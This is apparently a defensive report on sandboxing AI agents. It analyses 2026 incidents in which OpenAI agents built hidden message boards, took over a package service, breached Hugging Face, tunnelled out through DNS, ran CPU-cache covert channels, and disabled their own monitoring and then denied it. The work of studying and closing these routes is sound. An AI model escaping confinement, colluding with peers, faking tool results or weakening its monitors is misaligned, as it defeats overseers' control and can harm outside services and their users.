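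### Which controls would have stopped which step

Nobody has rerun the July evaluations with different controls, so what follows is inference from the published accounts.

A separate read-only credential for each run would have stopped the notes in May, if Artifactory enforced the limit. Responders could also have seen which run wrote what and cut off only that run. Such a credential probably would not have prevented the takeover in June, because the flaw turned an ordinary login into an administrator's and might have worked with any valid login. In July the service accepted messages without a login, so OpenAI would also have had to disable anonymous requests.

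Removing shared writable storage would have eliminated both message boards. That is difficult because a package cache is shared by design. Wijk and colleagues found that agents first noticed each other through the packages others had fetched, before any had deliberately sent a message. To close that path, each run would need its own copy of the cache, or staff would have to fill a shared one in advance and keep agents' requests from changing it. The first option uses more storage, and the second delays anyone who needs a new package.

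Separate storage would also have made the July 19 attack harder. Agents in a different run, using a different model, found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read. They used these to regain administrator access. But separate storage would not have stopped a single agent from reaching the internet.

Limiting Artifactory's outbound access would probably have blocked the most important step. A package service has no reason to contact a bug tracker or an application at Modal. If Artifactory could have reached only the package registries it served, the flaws of May and July would have given agents little beyond those registries. Some risk would have remained because strangers can publish on many registries. On July 13, agents placed a malicious package in an outside account and got Artifactory to fetch it, which led to a second takeover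 of the service. An allowlist that included the account's provider would have let the package through.

Something other than the service has to enforce this limit. From June 26, agents had administrator access to Artifactory, so they could have changed its settings. An independent cluster firewall would have kept the limit in place after the takeover. The refused connection on July 9 is some evidence that this works, because the agent controlled the whole virtual machine and still could not get past the outbound controls directly.

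On July 19, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, read 956 stored secrets, and created entry points that may have exposed internal systems to the internet. A firewall between Artifactory and the rest of the cluster might also have contained this attack, but only if the firewall's own credentials were stored elsewhere.

The example company should therefore put the outbound limit and the firewall that enforces it first, because they do not depend on the engineers finding every flaw in the package store. Individual credentials and separate storage are still worthwhile, mainly because they keep other agents from using what one agent discovers.

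### OpenAI's changes and GitLab's advice

On July 20, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound access from the research sandboxes. It deleted their private links to the web cache, required each workload to run in its own small virtual machine, and later removed Artifactory from this environment. The changes it announced in August overlap with advice on package services that GitLab had published two weeks earlier.

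| | GitLab's advice | OpenAI's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the service | Block routes that a program installing packages never uses | Isolate, restrict or replace every service the sandboxes can reach |
| The service's own connections | Permit only the registries it serves | No direct or transitive internet access for high-risk workloads, apart from a cached service for specific work |
| Monitoring | Alert on long connections, bulk uploads, repeated requests for missing packages and administrator calls | Detect intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes, and set tripwires |
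| Level of trust | Treat any service an untrusted workload can reach as if it faced the internet | Assume that any workload, service or machine may be compromised |
| Control of the network rules | Not covered | Separate controls at the sandbox and the cluster, which workloads and services cannot change |

GitLab's first recommendation is sensible but insufficient. GitLab wrote before OpenAI's full report appeared and described the administrator flaw as part of the July escape, but OpenAI had already blocked that route on July 5 and 6, and agents were back on the internet by July 8. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Blocking routes one at a time could therefore take a long time.

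GitLab's monitoring advice looks more promising. Traffic to a package service is repetitive, so unusual requests should be easy to spot. The data that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues contained about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, and agents relayed a 731 MB file through Artifactory. Even a simple alert on the number of new folders would probably have caught the board.

OpenAI's plan covers more, especially in preventing a compromised service from changing the rules that confine it. But its exception for cached internet access deserves some caution, because agents sent write requests through the earlier web cache in May. A cache that only returned pages saved in advance would be much safer than one that fetched whatever an agent requested. OpenAI permits live fetching for its other research workloads case by case.

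### Is communication between agents the problem?

OpenAI says that agent communication "is not problematic behavior on its own". It trains agents to share work through an official collaboration tool, and many useful systems depend on agents sharing work. The first note on Artifactory was also harmless, since the agent was only trying to get a missing file.

OpenAI believes the agents' improvised communication channels began as a side effect of training models to collaborate. Agents that have learned that other agents are useful may look for them even where nobody has provided a channel. Engineers who allow agents to communicate in one place should therefore expect them to try elsewhere.

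Communication also weakened some agents' restraint. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Others refused to participate, and some objected to particular tactics. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often joined because they wanted to help their peers, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

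A single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and later the first way to extract data from the company's servers, so it might have done serious harm even without the board. But the board led hundreds of agents to switch to the attack within hours.

A mediated channel could have allowed some of this communication, such as a request for a missing file in a fixed field, while blocking credentials and commands. Nobody has tested whether OpenAI's agents would have used only that channel. They built a second board soon after losing the first, so the other controls would probably still have been needed.

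### Would production prompts and monitors have been enough?

OpenAI also argues that its product safeguards would have made a large difference. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the software and system prompt from its products than with the simpler prompts it uses in research.

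That would be a very large improvement, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. It had also cut off access to the research model behind most of the attack, and Wijk and colleagues were told that even OpenAI's researchers could not use it, so the tests may have used a different model.

Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough with so many agents. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that the others used. The real number could be lower, since fewer agents would have been encouraging each other, but a prompt can't guarantee that it would be zero.

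OpenAI's second claim is that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these evaluations. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked tool results, but the agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning.

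The claim is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise these behaviours after studying the incident, so testing them on that same incident overstates their ability. Detection "more than a day before" the breach could also have come about two days after the agents reached the internet, so the monitor might have protected Hugging Face without keeping the agents inside the sandbox.

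No outside group has checked either claim. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say the removals did not affect their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they relied on to analyse the transcripts. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, some readers objected to the narrow scope and questioned whether the work was independent. One reader pointed out in reply that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice to examine more data.

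Monitoring also works only if people act on it. In June, responders following OpenAI's existing process correctly identified the message board and the evaluation behind it, but the run continued. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is working on software that stops the run when nobody responds to an alert.

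## Which paths stay open after the obvious ones are closed, and how are they found?

The example company has closed the direct routes from its agents to each other, the internet and the database, but information can still leave by routes that nobody built to carry messages. Butler Lampson described this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). In the paper, a customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson used the term "confinement" for preventing such leaks.

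The program in Lampson's paper can leak data in many ways. It could write the data to a file that its owner reads later, or encode it in the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information. More generally, a program can leak data through anything it can influence and somebody else can observe.

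Total isolation would stop a confined program from leaking data, but the program could then use no other program. Lampson proposed a less drastic rule, which lets a confined program call only services that are trustworthy or also confined. He expected that closing covert channels could take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting how much they carry instead, which would take fewer.

In the incidents and tests of 2026, agents got around closed networks mostly through support services, such as name lookup, logging, metrics and login. In tests, supposedly separate agents also communicated through hardware they shared. In some cases nobody had switched the boundary on, so agents needed no unusual route.

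### Name lookup on September 20

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent tried other search engines directly, and those requests failed. It then guessed which public benchmark the task came from, found the benchmark's dataset in the stored copy and searched it for the answer. When that failed too, it began testing the network.

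The web proxy blocked the agent's direct request to a public chatbot, but the environment's DNS resolver could still reach the internet, and the agent found a way to exchange messages with the chatbot through it. After a test question worked, the agent sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four it asked how to reach more of the web.

A resolver like the one in the example company's coding zone, which answers only for the proxy's name, would have closed this route. OpenAI has since restricted lookups to approved domains and record types. It also added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access.

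Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that a top-priority alert arrived less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first answer, and that a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. That delay made up about 90% of the time between the first answer and the stop, and was about five times the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had set for severe alerts after the Hugging Face intrusion.

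OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but it was of limited use while the run continued. Training already penalised this kind of behaviour, so a training penalty does not replace the need to close the path.

OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, which seems fair, since the agent asked a chatbot questions and did not break into anyone's systems. OpenAI still took it seriously because it was the first such incident since the company had tightened its network. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a wire report, dates the incident to September 2, but OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives September 20.

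### OpenAI's offline environment

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on October 1. On October 23 it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how it now confines models during training and evaluation.

OpenAI now runs frontier training and most evaluations without live internet access. Models learn to search, browse and use applications in what it calls an offline world, a large collection of stored and indexed web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that agents keep their browsers and coding tools but may communicate only with authorised agents. The agent was already using the offline copy on September 20, although some coverage presents the copy as a response to what happened that day. The pause was for strengthening the boundary around the copy.

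Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) lists several layers in that boundary: restricted containers, small virtual machines, identity checks, traffic filters, network segmentation and software that stops a run when it detects dangerous activity. The environment is still not completely cut off, because staff need some outside connections to operate and monitor the experiments.

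### How OpenAI's agents attacked the new boundary

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested the boundary with teams of agents running some of its most capable models, including the upcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber. The agents' goals were to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents in other sandboxes. They worked on isolated copies of the research infrastructure, and OpenAI gave them the infrastructure's source code, configuration details and notes on possible vulnerabilities. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

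Giving the attackers the plans makes the test harder to pass, but the result then doesn't depend on the design staying secret. Some tests also assumed that the inner protections had already failed. The agent started outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of the host machine, and OpenAI checked whether it could still reach the internet. This is probably the part most worth copying, because in an ordinary test the innermost control blocks the connection and the testers learn nothing about the controls behind it.

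After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reduced the environment's outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to OpenAI's post, quoted by Business Standard, the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. Under Lampson's rule, a logging service that a confined agent can write to must also be confined.

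*OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some agents also chained several flaws to escape from the small virtual machines. OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel and to three open-source projects for isolating programs: Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby. Some of this work predates the September incident, since the public notice for the Kata flaw dates from February, according to Diario TI.

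Another flaw was in Brotli, a compression library in common web software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that an attacker could run code on an affected system by sending it malicious data. The affected programs include Envoy, a proxy that many companies use. A proxy that inspects content may have to decompress it first, which can expose the component that enforces the boundary to attack. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security flaw, but they released no new version until October. A company that promptly installed every official release would still have had the flaw for those eight months.

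In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI reports no way to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. There could still be routes that are difficult to use, and easy routes that the monitors would notice. If an easy route sets off an alarm, protection depends on how quickly somebody stops the run, which took two and a half hours in September.

### Channels through shared hardware

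Two agents that share no network, file or service can still share a processor. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents in separate virtual machines exchanged made-up secrets through the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. One agent changed how quickly certain data loaded, and the other measured the difference. Firewalls and network monitors cannot detect this because nothing crosses the network.

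Tom's Hardware lists three more channels, which used the timing of shared storage, competition for processor time, and a store of security certificates in the offline web. Most of the channels were slow and hard to use, and in most of these tests OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a protocol. The tests therefore show that agents can operate a covert channel, but provide little evidence about whether agents would find one unprompted. A 2017 study had already linked two Amazon virtual machines through a cache, fast enough to carry a remote login session.

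As with fixed message fields, small secrets are the most exposed. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes, which is another reason to keep keys and passwords out of the sandbox.

The cache channel also needs two cooperating parties, so it matters which agents share a physical machine. If the company's mail readers and web readers share one, a covert channel could recombine the private data and internet access that the engineers separated. An attacker would have to mislead one agent of each kind into following the same protocol, which would be difficult, but running the two groups on different machines is cheap and removes the problem. OpenAI added checks to its monitoring for signs that models are trying to coordinate. That may help, though a monitor that checks agents' text for intent could miss a channel operated by a script.

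### Boundaries that nobody switched on

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, a third party's misconfigured test environment had left the internet reachable, so no hidden channel was needed. Trying once to load an outside page from inside the environment before the first run would probably have exposed the fault.

When two organisations share the work, nobody might make that attempt, because each can assume that the other has checked. The problem can also take a very long time to discover. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and became public about eight months later, in September, whereas OpenAI's monitor raised its September alert within minutes. GitLab's fail-open sandboxes carry the same risk.

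OpenAI describes another case, from tests the UK AI Security Institute ran with internet access left open. GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. While looking for a way in, it took two unsanctioned actions on outside services. The Institute named the lack of explicit instructions about internet use as a possible cause.

In one of those actions, the model used an access token that another AI developer's agent had left in public. A website had connected agents from two companies, and neither company could have seen this connection in its firewall rules. Clearer instructions might have helped, but if the exercise didn't need the internet, a rule allowing access only to the simulated network would have been more reliable.

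### Gaps in the monitoring

OpenAI's claim that its monitors miss no easy route depends on how much they cover. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour by agents inside the company. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) say they had access to the company's code and the monitor's prompts and configuration, and could interview about a dozen staff.

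METR found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* also reports METR's estimate that only 75 to 94% of internal traffic from agents running GPT-5.5 or stronger models fell within the monitors' scope. Even a perfect monitor would have missed anything in the remaining 6 to 25%.

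The exercise covered the system as of July 21, before changes OpenAI was already making, so the figures do not describe the monitors of September or October. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach adds new safeguards* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was extending monitoring to more of its training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this, so the findings are more informative to an outsider than OpenAI's assurance. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the 61-page report stays internal, and that OpenAI could redact the public summary and the evaluators would not be free to disclose the redactions.

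Agents have since weakened the monitoring during ordinary work. Clubic describes two cases from internal programming tasks in early October, shortly after training resumed. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to the security team, and one running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitoring module and then denied it. OpenAI says both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

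The agents could edit the software that monitored them, so no attacker or network flaw was necessary. The example company's coding agents could do the same if the code repository contains the firewall rules, the proxy's allowlist or the alert settings. Those files belong in a separate repository in the control plane that no agent can write to.

### A test routine for the example company

The company should start its list from observation, because design documents describe only the connections engineers meant to allow. The engineers can run a container of each type with a harmless task and record every address it contacts, including during start-up and shutdown. For each service on the list, they apply Lampson's test and ask what an agent can influence there and who can observe it.

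| Support service | What an agent could pass through it | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The names it asks for, and the answers | Answer from a fixed list and forward nothing |
| Logging | Any text in a log entry | Let agents write but not read, and give the log server no outside connection |
| Metrics | Numbers, and any labels the agent can choose | Have the collector fetch a fixed set of values |
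| Login | Account names and patterns of failed attempts | Let the gateway log in on the agent's behalf |

Logs can also carry text back in. If a web reader logs an error message that quotes a hostile page, and a coding agent later reads that log to find a bug, the page's instructions have crossed from one zone to another. Engineers should treat logs as untrusted text when they give them to an agent.

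Next come attempts to use paths that should be closed. These must run from inside a real agent's container, with the same account and settings, because a test from an engineer's laptop follows different rules. For the coding zone, the attempts might include the following:

| Attempt | Expected result | What it means if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the name of an outside website | No answer | Name lookup reaches the internet, as on September 20 |
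| Connect to an outside server by its numeric address | Refused | A direct route exists |
| Request an unlisted site through the proxy | Error from the proxy | The allowlist is inactive |
| Ask the package store to fetch from an unlisted site | Refused | The store is a transitive path |
| Contact a reading agent | Refused | The zones are not separate |
| Contact the cloud metadata address | Refused | Agents may be able to obtain cloud credentials |
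| Change an alert setting | Refused | Agents can weaken their own monitoring |

Message boards need a different test because they can't be detected from inside a single container. One test agent leaves a harmless marker on each shared service, and another looks for it. The company now has four groups of agents, so there are 16 ordered pairs of sender and recipient, including pairs within the same group. Testing each pair on six shared services takes 96 checks, which a script can run in minutes without a language model.

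Passing these checks only shows that at least one layer works. To test the others, the engineers can build a copy of the coding zone and remove one layer at a time. If they delete the network policy and the container still can't reach an outside server, the outer firewall is blocking the traffic. OpenAI's two new blocks on name lookup should also be tested separately, since a second block that nobody has tested alone may not be working.

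Decoys can help find paths that the list misses. The engineers can leave a fake database password in a file, add a fictional customer to the table, or set up a server that no job uses. The decoys must be worthless, and any use of them raises an alert. False alarms should be rare because legitimate work never needs the decoys, though the engineers should expect some from agents that are merely searching through files. A decoy token might have exposed the PocketOS agent's search for credentials before it found a real one. A capable model may also recognise a decoy and avoid it, so an unused decoy is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

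The routine has to run again after each change to the network, the container image or the agent software, and on a schedule in between. OpenAI's September gap appeared after months of work on security, and a model in training found it before the testers did. OpenAI now reserves computing power for continuous attacks by its own agents and includes such tests in the safety case for new training.

Few companies can match the scale of that effort. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, 200 billion tokens would cost $1 million. But cheap checks cover the most embarrassing faults. A single failed lookup or refused connection would have ruled out the September gap and probably the misconfiguration in Anthropic's case. Agents that search for unknown flaws are more useful after the script finds no faults.

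### Measuring the time to stop

Each drill should also measure how long the forbidden connection takes to trigger an alert, how long a person takes to acknowledge it, and how long after that the agent actually stops. The engineers should not warn the people on call, or they will measure a rehearsed response.

The damage grows with the total delay. If all four records agents make wrong changes at the gateway's limit of 20 an hour each, they would make 220 during a delay like September's, which was about two hours and 45 minutes. Stopping them within 15 minutes would limit that to 20. Halving the gateway's limit would also halve the damage, so a company that cannot respond quickly at night could lower the limits outside office hours.

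OpenAI improved between July and September. On July 19, responders began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The September delay seems to have had a different cause, because people who expect an automatic stop to work can be slower to act when it fails. A drill should therefore include a broken automatic stop, and the instructions should let the person on call end the run without first finding out why the automatic stop failed.

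Stopping an exchange between agents also requires closing the path it uses. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes how the wiki's administrator tried to remove the agents' messages by deleting pages in alphabetical order. One agent created a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. Blocking the agents' connection to the wiki would have ended the exchange, but only OpenAI could have done that at its own boundary.

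### What a clean test does not prove

Suppose 300 test agents try to escape and none succeeds. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the engineers can be fairly confident that the success rate is below 1%. But a company that starts 1,000 agents a week could still have as many as ten escapes a week, and if the agents can communicate, one that escapes may be able to help the rest get out.

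Even this modest conclusion assumes that later attempts resemble the tests. If 300 agents run the same model, they may all overlook a software flaw for the same reason. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes Januscape, a flaw that had been in Linux's virtual-machine software since 2010. Most systems never run the affected code, which handles virtual machines inside other virtual machines. A company could test its sandbox thoroughly, then enable nested virtual machines and expose code that hardly anyone had reviewed. Cybernews' *KVM sandbox fail* (2026) reports another escape from the same virtualisation software, which a researcher found through a reward programme for breaking out of a commercial sandbox.

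Diario TI reports that OpenAI's agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the exercise went on. This could mean that few remained, or that others remained but these models could find no more. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about, so each new model is a reason to repeat the test, even if the network has not changed.

Another limitation is that OpenAI's agents attacked purpose-built copies of the infrastructure. This is the responsible approach, but a copy may not contain the live system's configuration errors, such as the September gap. The simple probes therefore need to run on the live system, where they can do no harm. The public vulnerability notices support parts of OpenAI's account, but as Diario TI says, they cannot establish that the whole design works, and nobody outside the company has audited it.

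### The cost of working offline

If every service with an outside connection can leak, a company that trains models could remove those connections with an air gap, a physical separation from all outside networks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that research teams would then practically have to live in the data centres. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that he also doubted whether the extra security would be worth it. The same article cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who said that sandboxing is harder than the public thinks but still tractable.

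OpenAI's compromise keeps researchers connected but removes the models' access to the live web. Anthropic made a similar choice on October 9, when it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Both changes had drawbacks. OpenAI had already reported in August that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the September pause added 11 days of delay.

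The loss of realism is harder to measure. A stored page does not change, and a stored copy of a shop site cannot take an order unless somebody builds a working imitation. OpenAI says live access is unnecessary for training and most evaluations, but it has published no comparison of models trained with and without live access. Its customers' agents will use the live web, so some mistakes that training on live sites would have revealed may appear only after release. A model that detects it is using a stored copy of the web may also behave more carefully than it would elsewhere.

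A poor offline copy can encourage escape attempts. On September 20, the agent tested the network only after its searches had failed. Similarly, the first messages on OpenAI's package service followed a task that the agent could not complete. Engineers can make these attempts less likely by checking that the copy contains what each task needs and by letting the agent report that information is unavailable. They should also check what else the copy contains, because the agent had found the benchmark's dataset in it.

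OpenAI has not said which improvements would justify reopening live web access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes sandboxing as the protection for the research stage, and alignment testing and monitoring as the protections once employees and customers use a model. That division makes sense because a released agent that must book a flight or answer an email cannot work from a stored copy of the web.

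In the example company, the coding agents lose little by working offline, since the package store and stored documentation cover most of their needs. The records agents never needed the internet. The web readers are harder to take offline. Those that summarise regulations or product manuals could use copies of the pages refreshed each night, so their requests would never reach an outside server. Those that follow news or prices need the live web, and the company can make the risk tolerable by giving them no private data, no shared storage with other agents and a separate machine.
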